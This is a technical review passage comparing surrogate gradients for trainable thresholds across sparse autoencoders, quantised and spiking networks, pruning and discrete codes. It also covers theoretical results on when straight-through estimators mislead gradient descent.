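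Some surrogates fail. *WriteSAE* (2026) trained SAEs on the recurrent state that Qwen3.5-0.8B uses as internal memory. A Gated SAE with a hard gate lost nearly all its active latents in the first epoch. With a straight-through gradient, the gate stayed stuck at an L0 of about 0.5, and a soft sigmoid gate gave seven times the error at matched L0. JumpReLU trained stably with a window that narrowed from 0.001 to 0.00001, but it ended with 1,142 active latents, compared with 32 for BatchTopK, so it solved an easier problem. The Gated and JumpReLU runs also used different losses, so the surrogate may not be the only reason their outcomes differed.

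A controlled experiment would train the same JumpReLU SAE on the same data, with the same starting thresholds and L0 penalty, and change only the signal that reaches the thresholds. One group of runs would use the window, and another would use ProLU's rule, in which every active sample contributes. A third would use no surrogate and keep thresholds copied from a finished SAE. Each group would need several penalty strengths to trace its frontier, and several seeds to show which differences are larger than chance.

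The design has to specify whether the surrogate gradient also reaches the encoder. With an L0 penalty, ProLU-STE would send a gradient of λ to both the bias and the pre-activation of every active latent, exactly as ProLU-ReLU already does with an L1 penalty. The gradient to the pre-activation shrinks the outputs, so a version of ProLU-STE that kept it would still shrink them after the switch to L0.

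No one appears to have published this experiment. The kernel test in the JumpReLU paper changed the shape of the window, but every shape gave most of the weight to samples near the threshold. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes close to the third group, since its JumpReLU SAEs take their thresholds from the data and recalibrate them periodically, but it uses them to compare training objectives. Other recent work changes several things at once. For example, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU SAEs with a target L0, and BatchTopK SAEs with a fixed number of active latents.

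If the window beat ProLU's rule under the same L0 penalty, the accuracy of the gradient estimate would matter in practice as well as in theory. If the two performed equally well, JumpReLU's advantage over ProLU would come mainly from the penalty. If the copied thresholds did as well as either, the surrogate would matter only for finding good thresholds, not for how the encoder and decoder learn while the thresholds are changing.

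## Which surrogates are used in other sparse and discrete models?

Spiking neural networks commonly use surrogates that, like JumpReLU's, use only the inputs near a switch. Networks with rounded numbers, pruning masks or discrete codes mostly use surrogates that, like ProLU's, use a much wider range of inputs. These methods work well enough for practical use, but their switches differ from an SAE's gate in ways that limit the comparison.

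### Rounded weights and activations

Quantised networks store each weight and activation in a few bits to save memory and energy. With two bits, each value must be rounded to one of four levels. Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training can adjust the width of the steps and the range they cover.

Choi, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *PACT*, trained the upper end, a clipping limit α shared by all activations in a layer. The forward pass clips an activation x to between 0 and α, then rounds it to one of 2^k evenly spaced levels, where k is the number of bits. The backward pass treats rounding as the identity, which leaves

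∂*output/∂α = 1 if x ≥ α, otherwise 0

ProLU-ReLU has the same rule for its bias. For a clipping limit, however, the 1 used above the limit is the true derivative, because the output there is exactly α. Only the 0 used below the limit is a surrogate. With two bits and α = 3, for example, the levels are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and an input of 1.2 is rounded to 1. Raising α to 3.03 moves that level to 1.01, so the true derivative is 1/3, not 0.

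Rounding errors below the limit therefore do not directly affect α. Choi and colleagues started α well above typical activations and added a penalty on α² to reduce it. The penalty also helped in layers where the loss barely changed over a wide range of α. With 4-bit weights and activations, all five networks they tested came within about one percentage point of their full-precision accuracy.

Esser, McKinstry and colleagues (2019), in *Learned Step Size Quantization*, trained the step size s instead. Their method, LSQ, turns a value v into s · round(v/s), with v/s clipped to the range of available levels. If rounding is treated as the identity only where its derivative is needed, the product rule gives

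∂*output/∂s = round(v/s) − v/s

for values inside the range. The term round(v/s) is the ordinary derivative, because stretching the steps moves every level. The term −v/s is the surrogate's contribution. Outside the range, the derivative is simply the highest or lowest level. These are the values for s = 1 and levels from 0 to 3, with the PACT rule converted to the same units:

| v | Output | Ordinary derivative | LSQ | PACT |
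| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0 | −0.49 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Esser and colleagues argue that a value close to a switching point should have a larger gradient, because it is more likely to change level when the step size s changes. LSQ's gradient is larger near these points, unlike PACT's. On ImageNet image classification, a 2-bit ResNet-18 reached 67.6% accuracy with LSQ and 64.4% with PACT, compared with 70.5% at full precision. The better gradient may not account for the whole difference, since the LSQ network started from a trained full-precision network and the PACT network was trained from scratch.

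With the surrogate gradient, updates to s were 100 to 1,000 times larger than updates to the weights, relative to the size of each parameter. Esser and colleagues therefore divided the gradient for s by √(N·Q), where N is the number of weights or features in the layer and Q is the highest level. Without this correction, the 2-bit network did not converge at the normal learning rate, and it reached only 64.2% accuracy at a learning rate a hundred times smaller. Making the corrected gradient ten times larger or smaller lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. They trained with plain gradient descent and momentum, which doesn't rescale each parameter's gradient as Adam does, so an arbitrary factor in the surrogate is more likely to harm training here than in Taggart's experiments.

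The formula is still in use. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) presents it as the standard derivation for a learnable step size s, which it describes as balancing clipping errors against rounding errors.

### Spiking neurons

A spiking neuron is modelled on cells in the brain. It adds up its inputs over time in a membrane potential u, which gradually leaks away. When u reaches a threshold V, the neuron outputs 1 (a spike) and resets u. Otherwise it outputs 0. The forward rule is therefore the gate H(u − V), applied at every time step.

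*Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) describes the usual remedy, standard backpropagation with a smooth pseudo-derivative for the spike. This has allowed spiking networks to grow. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), the spiking network Spikformer reached 74.81% accuracy on ImageNet with 66.3 million parameters and four time steps. Learning rules that use only locally available signals, as biological synapses might, have not yet scaled as well.

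Most surrogates for spikes are symmetric bumps around the threshold. *A2SG* (2026) gives two typical examples, a box and a triangle, each covering potentials between V − β and V + β and keeping the same area whatever the width. The box is the rectangular window from JumpReLU training, with a bandwidth of 2β. For a threshold of 1, the pseudo-derivatives are:

| Potential u | Box, β = 0.5 | Triangle, β = 0.5 | Box, β = 0.1 | Triangle, β = 0.1 |
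| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A surrogate's width determines which samples contribute to the gradient, and its shape weights those samples. This is a reason to expect width to matter more, and the kernel comparison for JumpReLU SAEs supports it. The evidence from spiking networks is less clear. *A2SG*, which proposes an asymmetric surrogate, notes that researchers have mostly adjusted the width of symmetric functions and explored shape much less. *Surrogates, Spikes, and Sparsity* (2026) reports that the choice of function affects accuracy and how often neurons fire in the trained network, even though the surrogate is used only in training.

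The steepness of a smooth surrogate matters more in a deep spiking network than in an SAE, because the surrogate's derivative multiplies the gradient at every layer. The sigmoid pseudo-derivative with steepness k peaks at k/4. With k = 25 the peak is 6.25, so a gradient that passes through four layers of neurons near their thresholds grows by a factor of about 1,500. With k = 2 the peak is 0.5, and the gradient shrinks to a sixteenth of its original size. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a steep surrogate also distorts the gradient's direction, and that this distortion builds up with depth. An SAE has only one layer of gates, so these errors cannot compound.

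The closest parallel to a gating threshold is a trained spiking threshold. *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that training the threshold alone improved accuracy noticeably, training the leak rate alone lowered it slightly, and training both gave the best result, 77.22%. The paper's proposed surrogate, designed to tolerate different thresholds, kept its accuracy with both rectangular and triangular windows.

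A spiking threshold has a simpler role than a JumpReLU threshold. If spikes always have size 1, halving the threshold V has the same effect as doubling all the neuron's incoming weights, so training V helps only by making good settings easier to reach. In a JumpReLU latent, doubling the encoder row would also double the output, so rescaling the weights can't replace changing the threshold.

### Pruning masks

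Pruning removes weights or larger parts of a network to reduce the compute it needs or make it easier to study. *Training Sparse Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Subramanya and Babu, 2016) gives each weight a trainable number g between 0 and 1. The forward pass keeps the weight if g is above 0.5 and sets it to zero otherwise, while the backward pass treats this thresholding as the identity. One penalty lowers g, and another, g(1 − g), pushes it towards 0 or 1.

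For example, if increasing the weight's contribution would lower the loss, gradient updates raise g from 0.48 to 0.49 and eventually past 0.5, when the weight is restored to its full value. Srinivas and colleagues kept g in range by clipping it, which worked better than a sigmoid. They cut LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, from 431,000 weights to about 18,000, and its accuracy fell only from 99.20% to 99.19%. The method needs twice as many parameters during training because every weight has a gate.

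*Soft thresholds.* Weights can also be removed based on their magnitude. Vanderschueren and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Are Straight-Through gradients and Soft-Thresholding all you need for Sparse Training?*, store a raw copy of every weight and apply a soft threshold in the forward pass. The backward pass copies the gradient unchanged to the raw copy, even if the threshold set the weight to zero, so a removed weight can return.

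The ST-3 method uses a soft threshold, which subtracts the threshold from the magnitude of every surviving weight. With a threshold of 0.1, a small update that moves a raw weight from 0.099 to 0.101 changes the forward weight from 0 to 0.001. A hard threshold would change it from 0 to 0.101, about fifty times the change in the raw weight. When 99% of a small image network's weights were removed, training collapsed with a hard threshold and a straight-through gradient, but not with a soft threshold.

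ST-3's soft threshold is the opposite of Taggart's choice. It distorts weights in the same way that a negatively biased ReLU distorts a latent's outputs, which ProLU avoids by having a jump at its threshold. The distortion matters less for weights than for latents, because a weight has one value for all inputs and training can compensate by making the raw weight, for example, 0.1 larger. ST-3 also multiplies the surviving weights by a factor that partly restores their total size. Its threshold is not learned, but rises on a fixed schedule until enough weights are zero.

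*Removing whole experts.* Irureta, Imaz and colleagues (2026), in *DPMA*, use hard concrete gates to compress mixture-of-experts models, which take up a lot of memory because every expert has to be stored. Each expert has a gate with a trainable number φ. Random noise enters the gate during training, and with their settings the probability that the gate is not zero works out as

σ(φ + 1.6)

The probability of keeping an expert is 83% at φ = 0 and 8% at φ = −4. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of experts kept. This sum has an ordinary gradient, so a penalty can move it towards a budget.

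The gates can still end up partly open, so after 540 steps with soft gates, training switches to hard selection. For the remaining 360 steps, the forward pass keeps only the experts with the highest probabilities, exactly as many as the budget allows. The backward pass still uses the soft gates' derivatives, as in a straight-through estimator, so a dropped expert can be reinstated.

With 75% of the experts removed from the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, DPMA averaged 51.5% on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The best competing method, which removes the least-used experts, scored 44.8%. The full model scores 72.0%, and guessing would give about 34%. DPMA can also merge a removed expert into others or redirect its tokens, but on this model it did neither for 84% of the experts it removed. Most of the gain therefore probably came from choosing better experts to keep. Selecting experts by gradient descent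 does not guarantee a good choice, since DiEP, an earlier method that also does this, scored 35.7%.

The budget penalty matters most when many experts must be removed. When Irureta and colleagues left it out on a smaller model, OLMoE, almost every gate stayed open until the second stage began. Omitting the penalty lowered accuracy from 46.8% to 45.3% when half the experts were removed, but raised it from 57.1% to 59.0% when a quarter were removed, perhaps because the gates' starting values already ranked the experts well enough.

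Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). They needed no surrogate for the weights. After each optimiser step, they zeroed all but the largest entries of every weight matrix. A zeroed weight still has an ordinary gradient, because the output changes smoothly as the weight moves away from zero. If its next update is large enough, the weight can stay nonzero after the next round of zeroing.

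One method for finding circuits uses a surrogate gradient. A circuit is a small part of a model that carries out one task, such as closing a quotation mark. Each node (a neuron or a channel) has a mask parameter between −1 and 1. The forward pass keeps the node if the parameter is positive and otherwise freezes it at its average activation. This choice is a step function of the parameter, and the backward pass replaces its derivative with that of a sigmoid. Training minimises the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept.

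At the initial temperature of 1, this surrogate is 0.25 for a parameter at the switch and 0.20 for one at either end of the range, so a mask gets almost the same gradient anywhere in that range. A temperature of 0.1 would give 2.5 at the switch and 0.0005 at the ends. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues used an automatic search to choose this temperature and seven other settings, with about 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. Early results in each search were usually poor.

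The learned masks gave much smaller circuits than a method that ranked nodes by their estimated effect on the loss. Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss, but both kinds of model were pruned in the same way, so that difference comes from the sparse weights. The pruning often left in nodes that could be removed by hand. The researchers could not get hard concrete gates to match their sigmoid surrogate at finding circuits. When they used these gates to train sparse weights, the loss was slightly higher at every sparsity than with selection by magnitude.

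### Binary and categorical codes

In the codes below, a latent's output has no magnitude. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) wanted to keep information from being hidden in a latent's exact strength, so they took a TopK SAE and set each of the k selected latents to 1 if its pre-activation was positive. The backward pass uses the derivative of a sigmoid with a temperature of 2, which they found more stable than the plain sigmoid.

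A likely reason is that the wider sigmoid gives strongly active latents a larger gradient. If the temperature divides the pre-activation, a latent with a pre-activation of 8 has a pseudo-derivative of 0.009, compared with 0.0003 for a plain sigmoid. Latents outside the top k receive no gradient in either case.

Quirke and colleagues also tried the Gumbel-softmax method, but it could make training unstable when the gradient had to pass through TopK. They replaced TopK with GroupMax, which divides the latents into k groups and keeps the largest in each, and training became stable. For a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, they trained transcoders, which predict a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input. These are the sparse probing scores at four depths:

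| Layer | Ordinary | Binary, sigmoid surrogate | Binary, Gumbel-softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 |

The binary versions were more interpretable at most depths, although the paper's text describes them as worse before further fine-tuning. The binary versions also damaged the language model's predictions more. Some binary latents fired on over half of all tokens, while no ordinary latent in the same layer fired on more than 10%. These frequent latents were hard to interpret, and the binary models lost their advantage in interpretability when latents were weighted by how often they fire. Binary SAEs trained with Adam used almost none of their latents, so Quirke and colleagues switched to Signum, an optimiser that uses only the sign of an averaged gradient.

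Latents can also go unused when the code selects one winner per group. In *Binary Sparse Codes*, Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026) tested an autoencoder whose code has N groups of K cells, with one winner in each group. The forward pass outputs 1 for the winner and 0 for the others, and the backward pass uses the derivative of a Gumbel-softmax. This guarantees sparsity, but the same few cells can win every time, so a penalty compares each group's average use with equal use. The penalty is 0 for equal use and about 0.45 for four cells used 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time. A stronger penalty spreads use more evenly but worsens reconstruction.

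Vector quantisation chooses among learned vectors instead of cells. In van den Oord and colleagues' 2017 version, an encoder produces a vector z, and the forward pass replaces it with the nearest vector q in a codebook. The backward pass copies the gradient at q to z unchanged. This copying gives the codebook no gradient, so a separate loss pulls each chosen vector towards the encoder outputs assigned to it. Vectors that are never chosen are never updated, which is the same problem that dead latents have.

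The copied gradient doesn't depend on where z lies relative to q. In 2024, Fifty and colleagues proposed the rotation trick, which leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats q as a rotated and rescaled version of z and passes the gradient back through that rotation. Suppose z = (1, 0), q = (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient at q is (0, 1). The straight-through step gives z the same gradient, (0, 1), while the rotation trick gives it (0.6, 0.8), which is at the same angle to z as the original gradient is to q. Encoder outputs on different sides of the same q can therefore move in different directions, even when the gradient at q is the same.

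### How close are these cases to a gating threshold?

| Case | What is discrete | What is trained | Surrogate | Known weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clipping limit | Activation levels | One limit per layer | 1 above the limit, 0 below | Ignores rounding errors below the limit |
| Step size | Weight and activation levels | One step size per layer for each | Identity for rounding | Can fail to converge if not rescaled |
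| Spiking network | Spikes | Weights, sometimes thresholds | Bump around the threshold | Errors build up over layers |
| Gated weights | Whether a weight stays | One gate per weight | Identity, clipped | Doubles the parameters in training |
| Soft threshold | Which weights are zero | Raw weights | Identity | Shrinks surviving weights |
| Expert gates | Whether an expert stays | One gate per expert | None at first, then the soft gate's derivative | Needs a budget penalty and a hard stage |
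| Circuit masks | Whether a node stays | One mask per node | Sigmoid derivative | Needs heavy tuning, leaves spare nodes |
| Binary SAE | Latents | Encoder and decoder | Sigmoid derivative | Unused latents, very frequent latents |
| Vector quantisation | Choice of vector | Encoder and codebook | Identity | Unused vectors |

Spiking networks with a box or triangle surrogate are the closest to JumpReLU, because only potentials near the threshold contribute to the gradient. LSQ instead uses every value, which is easier to justify for rounding than for a gate. If v is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and s = 1, for example, values above 0.5 round to 1. Increasing s raises the upper level, which increases the average output at a rate of 0.5. It also raises the switching point, so some values drop to 0, which reduces the average at the same rate. The true slope of the average output is therefore 0,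 and LSQ's average gradient is also 0.

If larger values are more common, with density 2v, the ordinary derivative averages 0.75, the true slope is 0.25 and LSQ gives 0.08. LSQ's value is about a third of the true slope, but it is still much closer than the ordinary derivative. The surrogate works because a staircase jumps at every step, so each value within the range is close to a jump, and the −v/s term spreads the effect of each jump over the values around it. The approximation improves as the steps get finer. A gate has only one jump, at its threshold. ProLU's surrogates also use activations far above the threshold, which have no nearby jump to represent.

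A more basic difference is that a pruning mask is the same for every input, whereas moving an SAE's threshold switches only a few samples at a time. If the mask's parameter is 0.6 and the switch is at 0.5, the average loss stays the same until the parameter reaches 0.5, and then jumps. More data will not smooth out this jump, and there is no density of samples near the switch to estimate. The surrogate can only estimate the effect of flipping the mask from the slope of the loss at its current state. Hard concrete gates avoid this problem by adding noise, which makes the average loss smooth in φ even for a single input.

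The surrogate for an input-dependent gate can also peak away from the gate's threshold. In *Switchable Activation Networks*, Ale, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give each neuron a gate that opens when a probability p, computed from the input, reaches a fixed threshold. Their surrogate is the sigmoid's derivative, p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. If the threshold is 0.8, the surrogate is 0.16 at the threshold and 0.25 at p = 0.5, where the gate is closed. They also warn against judging such a network with soft gates, because later normalisation layers can undo the scaling. Accuracy may then look almost perfect even when very few gates would open under the hard threshold.

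The models also differ in how much depends on the surrogate. In a binary SAE, the output is flat in the pre-activation, so the encoder receives a gradient from the reconstruction error only through the surrogate. The same is true in vector quantisation. In a JumpReLU SAE, only the threshold needs a surrogate. A poor surrogate misplaces the thresholds, but the encoder can still learn directions from the latents that remain active.

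## When does a surrogate mislead gradient descent?

A surrogate misleads gradient descent when its average over the data points the wrong way, or when training with it settles somewhere other than a minimum of the expected loss. Let g be that average and ∇L the true gradient of the expected loss. A step of size η against g changes the expected loss by at most

−η⟨g, ∇L⟩ + ½Kη²‖g‖²

where ⟨g, ∇L⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors and K is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss. If the inner product is positive, a small enough step lowers the loss, even when g and ∇L point in quite different directions.

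A positive inner product does not guarantee that training settles. Suppose L = ½θ² and the surrogate is +1 for positive θ and −1 for negative θ. The surrogate always has the right sign, but with η = 0.1 a parameter that starts at 0.05 keeps jumping between 0.05 and −0.05. The surrogate also has to shrink as the true gradient shrinks, so that its rest points, where g is zero, lie close to those of the true gradient. In the rounding example with skewed inputs, the identity surrogate met neither condition.

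### Two results about the identity

Yin and colleagues studied a network that applies one weight vector w to m patches of the input, passes each result through a step function and adds up the m outputs with weights v:

y = Σ vᵢ H(w·xᵢ)

A network of the same form, with weights v* and w*, generates the targets. The loss is squared error and the inputs follow a normal distribution. The weights v have an ordinary gradient, but w needs a surrogate.

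When the surrogate is the ReLU derivative, the inner product of the surrogate gradient and the true gradient for w is a positive multiple of sin φ · (v·v*)², where φ is the angle between w and w*. The clipped ReLU gives a similar result. If the steps are small enough and w does not shrink to zero, training with either surrogate lowers the expected loss at every step and converges to a minimum or a saddle point. For the identity, the inner product is exactly twice as large as for the ReLU derivative, so the surrogate gradient also points the right way.

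The identity fails on the second condition. Besides the global minimum, the loss can have a bad local minimum at which w points directly away from w*. The two ReLU surrogates average to zero there, while the identity surrogate has length

2(m − 1)(sum of v*)² / (√(2π)(m + 1)²)

With two patches and v* = (1, 0), this is 0.089. As training approaches the bad minimum, steps using the identity surrogate start to raise the loss, and training cannot converge there. This may not be a drawback, because at the bad minimum a step against the identity surrogate moves w in the correct direction, towards w*. The surrogate is also zero at the global minimum, as it should be.

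The identity did worse in deeper networks. These are the test accuracies, in percent, for image classifiers with rounded activations:

| Network and data | Bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5, digits | 2 | 98.49 | 99.24 | 99.23 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 86.58 | 88.69 | 90.92 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 46.52 | 48.05 | 88.39 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 54.16 | 86.59 | 91.24 |

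Yin and colleagues tested whether the identity surrogate had merely failed to find a good solution by starting it from the two better 4-bit ResNet-20 solutions. Even at a learning rate of 0.00001, the training loss rose substantially within 20 epochs, and further training at normal rates ended at a much worse solution. The identity surrogate therefore pushes this network away from good minima as well, which the theorem for the small network does not predict.

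Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about the identity. Ying's network also has one hidden layer of step functions, but its output weights are fixed, half of them positive and half negative, and its hidden weights all start at zero. Under the identity surrogate, every hidden unit's weight vector then remains a multiple of a single vector u. When the network misclassifies an input x with label y = ±1, the update is

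u ← u + ηyx

This is essentially Rosenblatt's perceptron rule. It is also exactly subgradient descent, which extends gradient descent to losses with corners, on the convex loss max(0, −y u·x). For example, if u = (1, 0), x = (−0.5, 1) and y = 1, then u·x = −0.5 and the loss is 0.5. A step with η = 1 moves u to (0.5, 1), which gives u·x = 0.75 and a loss of 0.

| | Yin and colleagues | Ying |
| --- | --- | --- |
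| Output weights | Trained | Fixed |
| Starting weights | Any | Zero in the hidden layer |
| Inputs | Normally distributed, unlimited supply | Bounded, finite sample |
| Loss | Squared error | Hinge loss |
| "Stable" means | Training settles at a minimum | Replacing one training example changes the result little |

The results are compatible because they concern different networks and different kinds of stability. Ying guarantees that the trained network's convex loss is nearly as low on new data as on its training data. But that network can only separate its inputs with a flat boundary, as a perceptron does.

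An SAE is closer to the network of Yin and colleagues, since it trains its decoder on squared error, but the gates in that network always switch at zero, so the theorem does not cover a trained threshold. The theorem also depends on the distribution of the inputs. In the earlier rounding example, where the inputs were evenly spread, the ReLU derivative pushed the threshold to a useless value.

### A surrogate need not be the gradient of any loss

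Ying found a loss that the identity surrogate descends. For many surrogates no such loss exists, and ProLU-ReLU shows this in a few lines. Let an active latent have correct output c and squared error (m − c)². ProLU-ReLU assigns the same derivative to the pre-activation m and the bias b:

∂*L/∂m = 2(m − c)

∂*L/∂b = 2(m − c)

These are not the partial derivatives of any smooth function F(m, b). If they were, differentiating the first with respect to b would give the same result as differentiating the second with respect to m, because the order of differentiation does not matter. But the first cross-derivative is 0 and the second is 2. For an ordinary ReLU, both derivatives are 2(m + b − c), so both cross-derivatives are 2.

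The inconsistency shows up on a closed path that starts at m = 1 and b = −0.5, raises m to 2, raises b to −0.4, lowers m back to 1, and then lowers b back to −0.5. The latent is active throughout. The contributions from changing m cancel, but raising b at m = 2 adds 0.1 × 2(2 − c) to the loss, while lowering it at m = 1 subtracts only 0.1 × 2(1 − c). The surrogate gradient therefore gives a total loss increase of 0.2, even though m and b have returned to their starting values.

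The updates in the JumpReLU paper are not the gradient of a single loss, even with a perfect estimate for the threshold θ. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct output is x, and the latent computes z = ax with a trainable scale a. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty of λ = 0.3 when the latent is active. Training uses the ordinary gradient for a, which ignores threshold crossings, and the slope of the expected loss for θ. If both came from a single loss, the derivative of the first with respect to θ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to a. At a = 1, these derivatives are 0 and 0.3 − 3θ², and the second is −0.6 at the best threshold, θ ≈ 0.548.

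Yet when started nearby, small steps with these updates converge to the right point, a = 1 and θ = 0.548, where both updates and the full gradient are zero. A surrogate can therefore work without being the gradient of any loss, as long as its updates are zero at good parameter values and its steps lead there. But it lacks true gradient descent's guarantee that small steps keep lowering the loss and so cannot cycle.

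Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, found the same inconsistency numerically. They added up the surrogate derivatives of a small network's output around a circle in parameter space. The total was not zero, and it stayed nonzero when they used smaller steps.

They also showed how a surrogate can get the sign wrong. Their example replaces the hard step with a steep sigmoid, so that a true gradient exists for comparison. A first unit outputs g = 0.5 and feeds two hidden units through weights of 0.05 and 0.1. The final unit adds the first hidden unit's output and subtracts the second's. The forward pass uses sigmoids of steepness 100, and the surrogate uses the slope of a sigmoid of steepness 25. Leaving out positive factors that both paths share, their parameters give:

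| | True slope (steepness 100) | Surrogate (steepness 25) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path through hidden unit 1 | 0.0035 | 0.0114 |
| Path through hidden unit 2 | −0.0007 | −0.0173 |
| Sum | 0.0028 | −0.0060 |

The second hidden unit is almost fully on, so changing its input barely changes its real output. The flatter surrogate's output still changes with that input, and the unit's larger weight then reverses the sign of the total gradient.

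### Errors that build up over layers

Gygax and Zenke confirm that for one noisy neuron, a surrogate that matches the slope of the firing probability gives the exact derivative of the neuron's average output. This equality no longer holds when there are further layers. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2013 that the straight-through estimator might have the wrong sign when it passes through more than one hidden layer.

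Walker and colleagues explain that errors build up in a deep network because the slope that the straight-through estimator relies on comes from approximate slopes in the next layer. They prove that the estimator is unbiased if each unit's firing probability is a linear function of the outputs below it and the loss is linear in the final outputs. Real firing probabilities follow an S-shaped curve, which is nearly linear only over a short range. To keep units within that range, they add a training term that keeps each unit's input small relative to its noise.

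The accuracies above fit this account. On CIFAR-10 with two bits, the identity trailed the clipped ReLU by about 4 points in VGG-11 and by about 42 in the deeper ResNet-20. The two networks also differ in other ways, so depth may not fully explain why the gap was larger in ResNet-20.

### Weights that switch back and forth

*Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that occurs even with a single weight. Suppose the ideal weight is 0.8 and the available levels are 0 and 1, so rounding switches at 0.5. With suitably scaled inputs, the straight-through gradient is the rounded weight minus 0.8, which is −0.8 when the stored weight is below 0.5 and 0.2 when it is above. Gradient descent therefore repeatedly raises the stored weight quickly past 0.5 and then lowers it slowly back.

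The rounded weight spends about four steps at level 1 for every step at level 0, so it averages 0.8, the ideal value, but the network never uses that average. With a loss of ½(rounded weight − 0.8)², the loss is 0.02 at level 1 and 0.32 at level 0. The average over the cycle is 0.08, four times the loss from staying at level 1. A lower learning rate makes the swings smaller but no less frequent. Nagel and colleagues tested two more elaborate surrogates, which did not stop the swings either.

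Many 3-bit weights in MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, were still oscillating at the end of training. This corrupted the running averages that the network uses to normalise its layers. Recomputing those averages raised accuracy from 64.97% to 69.50%. Searching for the best level for each oscillating weight raised it to 70.12%, and freezing such weights during training raised it to 70.33%. ResNet-18, where each output combines many more weights, gained less than 0.1 points from recomputing the averages.

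Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan argue in *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) that oscillation can also be useful. They added a penalty to induce it. At three bits or more, their networks matched the accuracy of ordinary training with rounding, and stayed close to full-precision accuracy when given more bits than they had trained for. When a weight moves between levels during training, the rest of the network may learn to tolerate either level.

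An SAE threshold is less prone to oscillate than a rounded weight. The rounded weight's gradient jumps from −0.8 to 0.2 without passing through zero, so the weight cannot settle. An SAE threshold moves past only a few samples at a time, so the average surrogate gradient changes gradually and can reach zero, although noise between batches still moves the threshold around that point.

### Stopping at the wrong point

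A surrogate can also make a parameter settle at the wrong value. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (Yang and Aamodt, 2025) gives an example in which the loss is r³ − r/4 and r is θ rounded to a whole number. The loss is −0.75 at r = −1, 0 at r = 0 and 0.75 at r = 1, so gradient descent should lower θ. But the slope of the loss with respect to r is −0.25 at r = 0, and the identity surrogate uses that slope as the gradient for θ. Gradient descent therefore raises any θ between −0.5 and 0.5 until it reaches 0.5, where the gradient becomes 2.75 and pushes θ back down. θ stays near 0.5, although the loss is lower at r = −1. A smoother surrogate for rounding has the same problem, because it only multiplies the slope by a positive number.

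Ergen, Gulluk and colleagues (2023), in *Globally Optimal Training of Neural Networks with Threshold Activation Functions*, measured how far from the best solution straight-through training ends up. They showed that training a wide enough threshold network with weight decay is equivalent to a convex problem, so a solver can find the global minimum. For a two-layer network, the method lists every on/off pattern a hidden unit can produce on the training data, then chooses a weighted combination of these patterns. With three points on a line, a unit can produce six of the eight patterns, because it cannot switch on for only the middle point or for only the outer two.

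In experiments, the convex method reached a lower training loss than straight-through training did from any of five random starts. The surrogate may not explain the whole gap, since gradient descent with exact gradients can also stop at a local minimum. The number of patterns grows quickly with the dimension of the data, so listing them is practical only for small problems.

For an SAE's threshold, a narrower bandwidth reduces this error but makes the gradient noisier. Gygax and Zenke note that in spiking networks, making the surrogate approach the true step also leads to unstable training and poor performance.

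### Larger batches, annealing and extra loss evaluations

Larger batches reduce noise but don't change the surrogate's average, so they help when that average already points the right way. Yin and colleagues proved their result for unlimited data. On finite samples, they found that the loss fell more smoothly along the surrogate's direction as the sample grew. In an SAE, a larger batch also makes a narrower window practical, which reduces bias indirectly.

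Annealing starts with a wide surrogate and narrows it during training. For an SAE threshold, the wide surrogate lets many samples contribute to the gradient early on, and narrowing it later lets the threshold settle closer to the true stationary point. The benefit is less clear for rounded weights. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) argue in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* that sharpening a surrogate under plain gradient descent acts much like lowering the learning rate, because most weights then take longer to reach a point where their rounded value changes.

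Yang and Aamodt correct the surrogate by measuring the loss. Their method, FOGZO, scales the straight-through gradient to length one, gives it a random sign and mixes in a little random noise to get a direction v. It then computes the loss at θ + εv and θ − εv and uses

(L(θ + εv) − L(θ − εv)) / 2ε · v

as the gradient. If the loss rises along a direction that the surrogate considers downhill, the measured difference reverses the step.

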